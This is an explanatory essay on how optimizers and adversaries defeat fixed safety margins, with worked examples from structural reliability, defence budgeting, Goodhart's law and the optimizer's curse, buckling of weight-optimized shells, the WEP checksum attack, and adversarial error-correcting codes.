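# Why fixed safety margins fail against optimizers that search the boundary

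## What a safety margin is, and what changes when the load is chosen

A safety margin is the gap designers leave between the conditions they expect and the point where a system fails. A bridge can carry more than its heaviest traffic, and a boiler can hold more than its working pressure. Engineers usually size the gap from records of past loads and tests of materials, assuming that future loads will arrive by chance, much as past ones did. A fixed margin is one they set once and do not revise, even if something starts searching for a way past it.

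Some loads come from optimizers rather than from chance. An optimizer is a process that compares options by a score and picks high-scoring ones, whether or not it intends harm. Examples include a burglar looking for the weakest window, a design program that compares thousands of shapes and keeps the lightest one that passes its checks, and a machine-learning system that adjusts itself for as long as its score keeps rising. An adversary is an optimizer whose score rises when the system fails. A margin that is ample against weather, wear and bad luck may fail quickly against an optimizer, although in some systems it holds.

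### How engineers size a margin for random loads

The traditional tool is the safety factor, the ratio of a system's strength to the load designers expect it to carry. Sven Ove Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) dates the term to an 1858 engineering manual and reports that in the following decade a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. A safety margin is an added amount rather than a multiple, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. A beam with a strength of 160 and a load of 100, in the same unit, has a safety factor of 1.6 and a safety margin of 60.

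According to Hansson, the spare strength has to cover five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. Engineers can describe variation in loads and materials with probability distributions, but they have no such distribution for a mistake in the theory or the drawings. For this reason, Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable even where probabilistic methods exist (*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, 2011). A textbook passage in Elishakoff's NASA study, *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (2001), suggests that "factor of ignorance" would be a better name.

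For the part that probability does cover, the calculation is short. Treat strength and load as independent random quantities that both follow the bell curve, or normal distribution. The margin, strength minus load, then follows a bell curve too. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index β counts how many standard deviations lie between the average margin and zero, where failure begins:

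β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where β is the reliability index and Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. A table in Duke University's course notes *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) lists a failure probability of one in ten for an index of 1.28, one in a thousand for 3.09, and one in a million for 4.75.

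Suppose the beam's strength is 160 with a standard deviation of 12, and its load is 100 with a standard deviation of 16. The variances, 144 and 256, add up to 400, and the square root of 400 is 20. So β = 60/20 = 3, and the probability of failure is about 0.00135, or one in 740.

The factor of 1.6 does not settle this result alone. If both standard deviations double, the factor stays at 1.6 while β falls to 1.5, and about one beam in fifteen fails. Elishakoff rewrites the index to show the dependence. With s for the ratio of mean strength to mean load, and v for each standard deviation as a fraction of its own mean,

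β = (s − 1) / √(v² of load + s² × v² of strength)

As the safety factor s grows, the reliability index β approaches but never exceeds 1/v, where v is the standard deviation of the strength divided by its mean. If a material's strength has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, β cannot exceed about 3.3, however large s is.

The safety factor needed also depends on the shape of the load's distribution. For a beam of known strength and a load whose standard deviation equals its mean, Elishakoff's formulas give a factor of about 4.1 for a reliability of 0.999 if the load follows a bell curve, and about 6.9 if it follows an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common. Heavy tails, where extreme values are far more common still, make the problem worse. Engineers often cannot tell which distribution they face. Hansson points out that two distributions may fit test data equally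 well in the middle, where most observations lie, but differ greatly at the extremes, where failures occur.

Few designers calculate β for each building. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, describes how code writers choose standard multipliers for loads and standard divisors for strengths in advance, and calibrate them to a target index. The European building code sets that target at 3.8 over a working life of 50 years, which corresponds to about 7 failures per 100,000 structures. It raises the target to 4.3 where the consequences of failure would be severe and lowers it to 3.3 where they would be minor.

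### From random loads to chosen ones

A small probability of failure adds up over many beams. If 1,000 beams of the kind above each have an independent draw of strength and load, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000, or about 74%. A designer who knows the number of beams can return that chance to 0.00135 by raising each beam's index to about 4.7. This takes a mean strength of about 194 instead of 160, so roughly a fifth more strength offsets a thousandfold increase in exposure.

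Once something chooses the load, a safety margin can no longer rely on excessive loads being rare in nature. If any permitted load exceeds the strength, a capable search will find that load and apply it.

Suppose a rule caps the load on the beams at 150. Random loads reach 150 only about once in 1,100 draws, so the cap rarely matters for them. An adversary can apply 150 every time and will break every beam with a strength below that, which is about one in five. Now suppose the cap is 110. Only about one beam in 65,000 is weaker than that, so the beams are much safer against an adversary under this cap than they were against random loads without one. The beams' mean strength and scatter are the same under both caps, so the difference in adversarial failures comes from the cap alone. A margin calculated from the ordinary distribution of loads does not take the cap into account.

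If a load varies only in size, the worst case is obvious. Real loads also vary in position, direction and timing, and the combinations that cause failure may occupy a tiny region that random variation almost never reaches. Engineers have good methods for finding that region. In the standard method, which Vrouwenvelder describes, the analyst rescales every uncertain quantity to a standard bell curve and then searches for the nearest point at which the structure fails. The distance to that point is the index, β. For the beam with an index of 3, the nearest failure occurs where the load has risen to 138.4 and the strength has dropped to the same figure. Engineers use the distance to measure how rare that combination is, but an optimizer that controls the same quantities can choose the combination directly.

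Structural engineers are aware of the gap. Vrouwenvelder lists vandalism, demonstrations and terrorist attacks among the foreseeable actions on a structure but sets them aside as extremely hard to model, because "in general the aim is to get a load higher than the resistance". Hansson asks whether a designer's responsibility for safety extends to criminals and terrorists, but does not settle the question.

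### Defending against chance and against an opponent

The best way to divide a defence budget depends on whether the threat is chance or an opponent. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) considered a defender who divides a limited budget among several sites, where each unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a constant amount. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the highest impact when facing chance, but spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable site when facing an opponent. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site a share in proportion to its risk.

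The best way to protect against random strikes can differ from the best way to protect against an opponent who chooses the target. Consider two sites that would each lose 100 if struck, where random strikes hit site A nine times in ten and site B otherwise. The defender has a budget of 60, and each unit spent on a site reduces the loss there by one. Spending everything on A lowers the average loss from a random strike to 46, while an even split lowers it only to 70. But an opponent who sees all the money go to A will strike B and cause a loss of 100, whereas an even split limits the loss to 70 at either site.

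Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's own analysis. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker reads the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult, and carries out the third. Any ranking the experts choose becomes wrong once this attacker reads it, whereas a hazard map does not change where earthquakes occur.

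Secrecy does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker can do research too. In Brown and Cox's worked case, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of each plan to 200,000. In a conventional analysis, the defender expects plan B and puts the whole defence there. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, the attacker uses B the 60% of the time it would and otherwise turns to A, which is undefended. Concentrating on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, and covering both plans saves 576,000. Brown and Cox add that the conventional answer is correct if the attacker's research can shift the odds only a little. The case for spreading the defence therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn before acting, which the defender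 may not know.

Planning for a strategic attacker, one who observes the defences and picks the best target, could be wasteful if the attacker turns out not to be strategic. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, estimated the waste using property-loss figures for 47 American urban areas and a federal security budget of $675 million. They compared a defender who wrongly assumes a strategic attacker with one who wrongly assumes that the attacker's choices ignore the defences. Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker cost little, and assuming one was generally better even when the chance of a non-strategic attacker was well above 50%. In their model, the defender knows a good deal, including the exact probability that a non-strategic attacker would strike each city.

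An opponent's choice can even help the defence, because it is predictable. The 2019 paper *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* examines ten cities with very unequal expected losses.

*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* measures how much a defence helps when any of ten cities may be attacked. The benefit averaged 53% against an attacker who picks the most valuable undefended city, and less than 9% against attacks that fall at random. Because so few cities are worth attacking, the defender can cover the ones an opponent would want, whereas random attacks mostly land on undefended cities. For any given defence, though, an attacker who picks the best target does at least as much damage as one who picks at random.

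### When the search acts on a measurement

The beam example assumes that the beam's strength is known. More often, designers cannot observe the true boundary between safe and unsafe, so they rely on a measurable proxy and accept any option that scores above some threshold. The search then exploits errors in the measurement as well as weaknesses in the system.

Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure loses its link to what it measured once people optimize it. In Goodhart's original wording, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

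- Regressional: a high score is partly merit and partly measurement error, so anyone who selects for the score selects for the error too.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds the range of the instrument that measures it.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between the measure and the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them.
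- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the measure, as in the story, possibly untrue, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

All four variants grow with optimization pressure, which is how strongly the search selects for its score. One simple measure of pressure is the number of options compared, which gives exact figures for the regressional variant.

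An analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates are unbiased, so each is as likely to be too high as too low. If the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, even though the option is worth zero. This is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to be overrated even when every estimate is unbiased. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

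The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values are further apart, though less than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original paper's simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

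The overestimate also grows with the number of options. If all of them are actually worth zero, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 among ten options, 3.2 among a thousand and 4.9 among a million. The overestimate grows slowly but without limit, so it eventually exceeds any fixed allowance for error.

Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 beam designs, each with a true strength of 160, using unbiased tests whose errors have a standard deviation of 12. The best-looking design will appear to have a strength of about 199. If the engineer trusts that figure and keeps the safety factor at 1.6, the permitted load rises from 100 to 124, and the true safety factor falls to 1.29.

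Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by moving it towards the prior mean, the value the analyst expected before seeing the estimate, and they move it further when the estimate is noisier. In the simplest version, the corrected value is the prior mean plus a fraction of the gap between the estimate and the prior mean. That fraction is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For three options whose true values are identical, the fraction is zero and the disappointment disappears. The correction is only as good as the analyst's estimates of those variances, and a wide search will favour options whose errors the analyst has underestimated.

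### Four ways a search defeats a margin

A search can choose the worst load, use up the slack, select options whose safety someone has overestimated, or move to something the margin does not measure.

An adversary must control the load to choose the worst one. The adversary who applies 150 to every beam has that control, and a lower cap takes it away.

Using up the slack requires control over the design or how it is used. Hansson cites research in which drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Because the *Titanic* could float with four of its sixteen compartments flooded, its owners provided lifeboats for only about half the people aboard. Design software can make the same trade deliberately. The Duke notes describe a method in which the program adjusts the safety factor along with other quantities to minimize the cost of construction plus the cost of failure times its probability.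 This is sensible if the probability is right, but if it is too low, the program will make the design too weak.

An optimizer can select options whose safety is overestimated even if it has no control over the loads. This requires only many candidates and some error in the estimates, as with the 1,000 beam designs.

If an optimizer moves to something the margin does not measure, the margin stays intact but no longer protects against failure, and making it larger does not help. One form of this is the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option closest to a forbidden one that serves the same end but falls outside the wording of the ban.

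None of this requires malice, but malice changes the problem. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, compares designing security protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify their users, to programming a machine that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* contrasts that machine with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random faults. An optimizer that is indifferent to safety falls between the two. A program that trims weight from a beam gains nothing when the beam breaks. It approaches the point of failure because lighter beams are closer to breaking, and it will move away from that point if the designer adds a realistic penalty for failure to its score. An adversary gains from the failure itself. The defender can sometimes make an attack less attractive, as Brown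 and Cox suggest, but can seldom change the attacker's goals, and so has to restrict what the attacker can do or learn.

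## Thin shells and columns designed for least weight

A program that designs thin columns, panels and shells only to minimize weight can use up a margin that engineers are relying on. These structures often fail by buckling, in which a part under compression suddenly bends sideways. The design that looks lightest for its strength can also be the one that small manufacturing flaws weaken most.

### Buckling and small flaws

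A thin ruler pressed at its ends stays straight until the load reaches a certain level, then bows. Bushnell, in *Shell Buckling*, explains that a thin wall is far stiffer against compression along its surface than against bending, so it can store a lot of energy in compression while hardly changing shape. When the wall buckles, that energy goes into bending, and the wall has to bend a long way to absorb it.

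A perfectly straight elastic column with hinged ends buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the material's stiffness, I measures how well the cross-section resists bending, and L is the length. A structure can buckle into different shapes, called modes, each with its own critical load. A column made of thin plates has an overall mode, in which the whole column bows, and local modes, in which its plates ripple.

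Real columns are never perfectly straight. In the simplest theory, a column with a slight bow bends further by the size of the bow divided by (critical load/load − 1). The extra bend equals the original bow at half the critical load and is nine times the original bow at 90% of the critical load.

Behavior near the critical load depends on the buckling mode. A flat plate can carry more load after it buckles, so a small flaw does little harm. A thin cylinder compressed along its axis can carry less load as its buckles grow, so a flawed one collapses before it reaches the critical load.

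The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out the size of this loss in his 1945 thesis. Let s be the load as a fraction of the critical load, x the depth of the buckle, and δ the depth of a flaw of the same shape. If the structure weakens when it buckles one way but not the other, the forces near buckling balance when

(1 − s)x − ax² = sδ

where a is a positive constant. The left side can never exceed (1 − s)²/4a, so no balance is possible once sδ is larger than that. The collapse load therefore satisfies (1 − s)² = 4asδ, and for small flaws the fraction of strength lost is about 2√(aδ). If the structure weakens equally in both directions, bx³ replaces ax², where b is another positive constant, and the loss grows as δ to the power 2/3. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, derive the 2/3 law for a simple column.

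With a and b both set to 1 and the flaw measured in wall thicknesses, the equations give these losses:

| Flaw, in wall thicknesses | Strength lost, 1/2 law | Strength lost, 2/3 law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 32% |

Under the 1/2 law, a structure that loses 46% with a flaw one tenth of the wall thickness still loses 6% with a flaw one thousandth of the thickness. If the loss were proportional to the flaw, the second figure would be less than half a percent. Better workmanship that makes small flaws a hundred times smaller therefore reduces the loss only about tenfold.

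### Why minimizing weight brings modes together

For example, a square tube might have to carry a load of 100. Its overall buckling load is proportional to its wall thickness times the cube of its width. Its walls ripple at a load proportional to the cube of their thickness, divided by the tube's width. If the first design buckles overall at exactly 100 and its walls ripple at 400, it has a fourfold margin against rippling.

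A program can make this tube lighter by thinning the walls and widening the tube just enough to keep the overall buckling load at 100. This saves material because width adds more to the overall buckling load than thickness does. It also lowers the local buckling load, and the program has to stop when that load also falls to 100, which uses up the fourfold margin. By then the tube is 15% wider, its walls are 34% thinner, and it weighs 24% less.

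A program that can adjust more dimensions can make more buckling modes occur at nearly the same load. Stroud's *Optimization of Composite Structures* describes a NASA program that designed a flat aluminium panel with stiffening ribs. The lightest panel had four buckling modes at exactly the design load, and many others less than 1% above it. Some engineers used to aim for this result. In an older method that Stroud describes, the designer sets the overall and local buckling loads equal to the applied load and solves for the dimensions.

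### How harmless modes become dangerous together

The standard example is a model column that the engineer van der Neut analysed in 1969. It has two flat plates, called flanges, joined by webs that do little more than hold them together. The load on the column stays roughly constant after overall buckling, while the flanges can carry more load after local buckling. Neither mode alone makes the column sensitive to flaws, but the two together can (Byskov, 2004, *Mode Interaction in Structures*).

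When the column bends, the flange on the inside of the bend takes more compression and its ripples deepen. A rippled flange is less stiff, so the column bends further, which compresses that flange even more.

A small model shows why the distance between the two critical loads matters. Let x be the bend of the whole column and y the depth of the ripples in the inner flange. Let P be the load, P₁ the overall critical load and P₂ the local one. With positive constants c and d, take the energy to be

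½(1 − P/P₁)x² + ½(1 − P/P₂)y² − cxy² + dy⁴

The term cxy² represents the interaction, and it vanishes if either x or y is zero. For a given ripple depth, the column settles at the bend that minimizes the energy, x = cy²/(1 − P/P₁). Putting this back into the energy leaves a y⁴ term with the coefficient

d − c²/[2(1 − P/P₁)]

If this coefficient is positive when the flange starts to ripple, at P = P₂, the column can carry more load after buckling, but if it is negative, the load drops. With c = 0.5 and d = 1, the coefficient falls from 0.75 when P₂ is half of P₁ to −1.5 when P₂ is 95% of P₁, changing sign at 87.5%. As the two loads converge, the coefficient becomes negative however large d is, and when they are equal, the loss follows the steeper 1/2 law.

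Kouhia and colleagues describe the same pattern in stiffened plates and in the Augusti model, another standard two-mode example. These structures are stable after buckling when their critical loads are far apart and highly unstable when the loads are close.

### Thompson and Hunt's warning

In a 1974 paper, "Dangers of Structural Optimization", Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt made the general argument that optimizing a structure against buckling tends to make its buckling modes coincide, and that the resulting structure can fail as suddenly as a thin shell. In their 1973 monograph, they had already examined optimized versions of van der Neut's column and of a truss column, a long open framework of slender bars.

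Byskov's account of later work supports the main claim but limits it. The truss column can bow as a whole, or its bars can bow between joints. Neither mode is sensitive to flaws on its own, but the combination is, especially when the two critical loads coincide or the bars' load is lower. However, the early analyses overestimated this effect because they ignored that the bars run continuously through the joints. Van der Neut's column can be sensitive, neutral or insensitive to flaws, depending on the ratio of its critical loads.

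An optimized design may still be the right choice even if it is sensitive to flaws. Byskov notes that the "naive" optimum, the design that is best if flaws are ignored, may still be the best once they are included. For example, if the program keeps the square tube's original weight and maximizes strength instead, the loads for both modes rise to 159. Flaws would have to remove 37% of that strength before the new tube was weaker than a flawless tube of the old design. The danger comes from loading the new tube as if it could carry the full 159.

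### How large the shortfalls are

Stroud calculated that a bow of 0.3% of the length, about 2.3 mm, could reduce the buckling load of his aluminium panel by 45%. In *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, Peek and Triantafyllidis report that a lattice dome in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40% of the theoretical buckling load of a perfect dome. This failure doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from optimization.

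Cylinders provide the most test data. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) reports that early test cylinders sometimes buckled at only 10% of the theoretical load. Engineers responded with knockdown factors, which multiply the theoretical load to bring it down to about the lowest test results. For an unstiffened cylinder of radius R and wall thickness t, Ning (2015), in *Imperfection Insensitive Thin Shells*, gives the NASA factor as

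1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−√(R/t)/16))

The knockdown factor is 0.58 for a cylinder whose radius is 100 times its wall thickness, 0.32 at 500 times and 0.22 at 1,000 times. For cylinders with closely spaced, moderately large stiffeners, an earlier NASA guide suggested 0.75, but designers usually prefer 0.65, the lowest value in a review of tests.

These factors do not measure the harm done by optimization. Byskov points out that a plain cylinder has many modes at nearly the same load because of its shape, even if nobody has optimized it. Reducing weight also doesn't have to make a design more sensitive to flaws, since stiffened cylinders are usually both lighter for the same strength and less sensitive. The factors can also be too cautious for modern manufacturing. NASA notes that carefully made cylinders often reach 70% to 90% of the theoretical load.

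A fixed knockdown factor reduces the calculated strength of every design by the same proportion, so a program searching for the lightest design does not favor those that are less sensitive to flaws. It may even select a design that loses more strength to flaws than the factor allows for, particularly if that design differs from the structures in the original tests.

### Including the flaw in the search

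The alternative is to calculate the strength of each candidate design with a flaw already in it. In *Optimization of an Axially Compressed Ring and Stringer Stiffened Cylindrical Shell*, Bushnell (2007) tried this with his program PANDA2. The program minimized the weight of an aluminium cylinder, 25 inches in radius and 75 inches long, stiffened by internal rings and external lengthwise ribs, for a compressive load of 3,000 pounds per inch of circumference.

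PANDA2's design for a perfect shell weighed 31.81 pounds for half the cylinder. The margin against general buckling, which involves the whole shell, was close to zero, and so were several local margins. Bushnell then gave the shell a flaw in the shape of its general buckling mode and ran the program with several settings. When PANDA2 could adjust the size of the flaw, half the cylinder weighed between 39.40 and 41.89 pounds, 24% to 32% more than the perfect shell. With the flaw fixed at a quarter of an inch, it weighed 56.28 pounds, which Bushnell considers too conservative because inspectors could probably detect such a flaw.

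The new designs also separated the loads at which the different modes buckle. In the lightest design, general buckling would occur at about 1.9 times the design load, while several local margins stayed close to zero. PANDA2 had to make the whole shell stiffer because the initial bend grows under load, and too much bending would overload the skin and ribs. By the simple formula given earlier, a flaw grows by about 1.1 times its own size if the critical load is 1.9 times the design load, but by 20 times if the critical load is only 5% above the design load.

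Bushnell also tried a common shortcut that uses a fixed margin, designing a perfect shell for twice the load. The resulting shell weighed 46.83 pounds, more than those from most of the flawed-shell runs. Analysis with a more detailed program showed that it would collapse by folding evenly around its edges, a kind of failure PANDA2 cannot predict.

A program can also search for shapes that flaws barely affect. Ning used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs found so far, to choose the cross-section of a cylinder. For each candidate, the program calculated the buckling load of the perfect shell. It then recalculated the load with a flaw in the shape of the shell's critical mode, once inward and once outward. The candidate's score was the lowest of the three loads. The search produced wavy cross-sections, and tests confirmed that composite shells with these cross-sections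 were insensitive to flaws. The shells also carried more load for their weight than almost all previously reported stiffened shells.

Kouhia and colleagues made sensitivity to flaws an objective alongside cost. For their column, the best designs used the weakest material allowed and a thicker cross-section. With composites, sensitivity depends on what the designer optimizes for. NASA cites laminates that became more sensitive to flaws when optimized for buckling strength, but adds that designers can arrange the fibres to both raise the buckling load and reduce the sensitivity.

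### Limiting the probability of failure

A designer can treat flaws as random, rather than assuming a single flaw, and minimize weight subject to a limit on the probability of failure, or equivalently a minimum reliability index. The 1989 paper *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures* did this for a column on an elastic foundation. It modelled the column's shape errors as a random process with an assumed correlation along its length, and found that these errors significantly changed the optimal design.

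Under such a limit, the program can remove material only while the calculated probability of failure stays low enough. It will usually remove material until it reaches the limit, so errors in the flaw statistics matter a great deal. Suppose flaws follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 wall thicknesses, and the limit is one failure in a thousand. The structure must then survive a flaw of 0.033 wall thicknesses in either direction. Under the 1/2 law with a = 1, its perfect buckling load must be about 1.43 times the load it has to carry. If the true standard deviation is twice as large, one structure in ten will fail instead of one in a thousand.

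### What the list of flaws has to contain

Both remedies depend on knowing which flaws will occur. NASA advises accepting a design on analysis alone only if tests have validated the model and the model includes either measured flaws or flaws at least as large as any expected. Surveys of real cylinders help, because each manufacturing process tends to leave a characteristic pattern of flaws. A cylinder made from several curved panels, for example, is usually slightly oval and has waves that match the number of panels. Estimating the probabilities takes data from many such cylinders.

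Where data are lacking, an engineer can calculate the worst flaw, as an adversary would. Peek and Triantafyllidis do this for trusses whose bars buckle before the whole framework does. They find the combination of buckling bars that makes the load drop fastest, and derive the worst flaw from it. They show that bent bars and off-centre connections do the most damage, and that the resulting loss of strength follows the 2/3 law. Bars of the wrong length and misplaced joints matter much less when the flaws are small.

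An analysis can miss a weakness even when it includes the flaw that causes it. Byskov describes a widely used approximation that wrongly predicts no sensitivity to flaws in a truss column with clamped ends, because positive and negative contributions along the column cancel out. A program that relied on this approximation would not penalize designs for bringing the buckling modes together.

The list also has to cover conditions of use, such as temperature. In another of Stroud's examples, the program designed a stiffened composite panel for a single temperature. It chose a fibre direction that left the skin carrying almost no compression at that temperature, and made the skin only 0.1 mm thick. Warming the panel by 18 °C reduced its buckling load to 20% of the design load. A similar panel with the fibre angle fixed at 45° was hardly affected. Stroud points out that a panel with a buckled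 skin may still carry load, so the loss of total strength could be smaller. His remedy is to have the program check every candidate design against several loads, temperatures and flaws, but this protects only against the ones the designer includes.

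## Checksums, error-correcting codes and secret keys

Communication engineers can compare random and chosen failures exactly, because a message of a given length can be corrupted in only a finite number of ways, and they can count how many of those get past a safeguard. The safeguard is usually extra bits, which may form a checksum that reveals damage, a code that lets the receiver repair it, or a secret key that an attacker would have to guess.

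### The checksum in WEP

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi. A WEP device calculated a 32-bit checksum from each message, appended it, and encrypted the two together as a packet. The receiver decrypted the packet, recalculated the checksum, and dropped the packet if the two values differed.

The checksum was CRC-32, which engineers had designed to catch transmission errors. It treats the message as a string of bits and keeps the remainder from a kind of long division. If noise scrambles a packet thoroughly, the checksum still matches the message about once in 4.3 billion cases, because there are 2³² possible checksums. CRC-32 also catches every burst of errors up to 32 bits long.

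WEP's designers relied on the same checksum to stop deliberate tampering. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed that an attacker can flip any bits of an encrypted message and have the checksum pass every time. The attack uses a property called linearity. Let x ⊕ y be the string that has a 1 wherever x and y differ and a 0 wherever they agree. For two messages of the same length, the checksum c satisfies

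c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y)

An attacker who wants to flip a set of bits Δ therefore knows that the checksum will change by c(Δ), whatever the message is. (In practice CRC-32 also adds a fixed constant, which the attacker can calculate and cancel.)

The attack works even though WEP encrypts the packet. WEP uses the key to generate a long string of bits, called the keystream, and combines it with the message and checksum using ⊕. Flipping a bit of the encrypted packet therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted one. The attacker only has to flip the message bits marked by Δ and the checksum bits marked by c(Δ), without decrypting anything.

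A small example uses a four-bit message and a three-bit checksum. The messages 1000, 0010 and 0001 have the checksums 101, 110 and 011. The checksum is linear, so the message 1010 has the checksum 101 ⊕ 110 = 011, and the sender encrypts 1010011. With the keystream 0110100, the encrypted packet is 1100111. An attacker who knows neither the message nor the keystream can flip the last bit of the message by XORing the packet with 0001011, which is the change 0001 followed by its own checksum. The packet becomes 1101100, which the receiver decrypts to 1011000. The message is now 1011, whose correct checksum is 000, so the packet passes the check.

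For each change to a message, exactly one of the 4.3 billion possible changes to the checksum will pass. Random noise produces that change only by luck, but an attacker can calculate it. A longer checksum of the same kind would not stop the attacker. With 64 bits, random corruption would pass about once in 18 billion billion cases, but a calculated change would still pass every time.

Tampering also lets an attacker read messages. Borisov and colleagues describe changing the destination address of an encrypted packet, so that the access point, which has the key, decrypts the packet and forwards it to the attacker's computer. Another attack exploits a checksum that most internet connections use in addition to WEP's. If the attacker flips two bits that are 16 places apart, this checksum stays valid only if the original bits differed. The recipient acknowledges valid packets and ignores the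 others, so each attempt reveals one bit of information about the message.

Replacing CRC-32 with a nonlinear checksum would stop the calculated flips, but an attacker could still forge messages because anyone can compute a checksum that involves no secret. An attacker who learns the full content of one packet can work out its keystream and use it to encrypt a new message with a correct checksum. The reused keystream doesn't prevent this, because WEP receivers have to accept the same keystream repeatedly. According to Borisov and colleagues, any function without a key fails in this way.

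### How many errors a code can correct

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can recover the original even when some bits arrive wrong. The rate of a code is the length of the message divided by the number of bits sent. A code with a rate of 0.5 sends twice as many bits as the message contains, and the extra bits are its margin.

The simplest code repeats each bit several times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. With five repetitions, a 200-bit message becomes a block of 1,000 bits. If noise flips 100 of those bits at random, fewer than two message bits are decoded incorrectly on average. An adversary who can choose which 100 bits to flip can corrupt 33 message bits by flipping three copies of each.

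Other codes do far better than repetition, and Claude Shannon worked out the limit for random errors in 1948. If noise flips each bit independently with probability p, the highest rate at which the receiver can reliably recover the message is 1 − H(p). Here H is the binary entropy function:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The limit comes from counting. In a long block of n bits, there are roughly 2^(nH(p)) ways to place pn flips. A receiver who recovers the message can also tell which of these patterns occurred. But n received bits can distinguish only 2^n cases, so at most n − nH(p) bits are left for the message. For p = 0.1,

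H(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469

and the highest rate is 0.531. A long enough block can therefore carry about 531 message bits per 1,000 while noise flips a tenth of them.

Codes have to meet a stricter condition if an adversary chooses which bits to flip. Any two valid blocks must differ in more than 2pn positions. Otherwise, the adversary can turn one into a block halfway between the two, and the receiver cannot tell which one the sender sent. Random noise almost never moves a block straight towards the nearest other valid block, so a code for random errors can leave some valid blocks closer together.

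Nobody has an exact formula for the best rate against an adversary, but Guruswami and Smith (2018) note in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* that it is much lower than the random-error rate. For p below one quarter, standard results put it between 1 − H(2p) and H(½ − √(2p(1 − 2p))). A designer can reach the lower bound by adding valid blocks one at a time, each far enough from all the others.

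| Share of bits flipped | Highest rate, random flips | Highest rate, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.531 | between 0.278 and 0.469 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | between 0.029 and 0.082 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 |

If a tenth of the bits are flipped at random, a code needs 469 spare bits in every 1,000. If an adversary chooses which bits to flip, the code needs at least 531 and at most 722. The adversary increases the required margin by between 13% and 54%, but the designer can still provide it.

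When an adversary can flip a quarter of the bits, no fixed proportion of spare capacity is enough. Every two valid blocks must differ in more than half their positions. In any single position, at most about half of all pairs can differ, which happens when half the blocks have a 0 there and half have a 1. Pairs in a large collection of blocks therefore differ in at most about half their positions on average. Because so few blocks can meet the condition, the share of bits that carries the message falls towards zero as the blocks get longer. Random flips at the same level still leave room for 189 message bits in every 1,000.

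A code can also fail without an adversary if its designer assumed the wrong kind of noise. Guruswami and Smith point out that one family of efficient codes reaches the best rate for independent errors but fails badly when errors come in long runs.

### Hiding the code from the adversary

The adversary's advantage comes from knowing where flips do the most harm. If the sender and receiver share a secret, they can hide those places from the adversary.

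In the repetition example, the sender and receiver could agree in advance on a secret shuffle of the 1,000 positions, so that the adversary would not know which five belonged to the same message bit. But the adversary can still see the values of the bits. If half of them are 1s and the adversary flips only 1s, a fifth of the 1s change, and about six message bits come out wrong. The sender can prevent this by also combining the block with a secret random string, using ⊕, so that its bits reveal nothing about the message. The adversary's 100 flips then do no more damage than random ones, and fewer than two message bits come out wrong on average.

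The same method works with better codes. Guruswami and Smith explain that a secret shuffle and a secret random string allow rates close to 1 − H(p), even if the adversary has unlimited computing power. With a quarter of the bits flipped, the sender and receiver can communicate at a rate close to 0.189, which is impossible without a secret.

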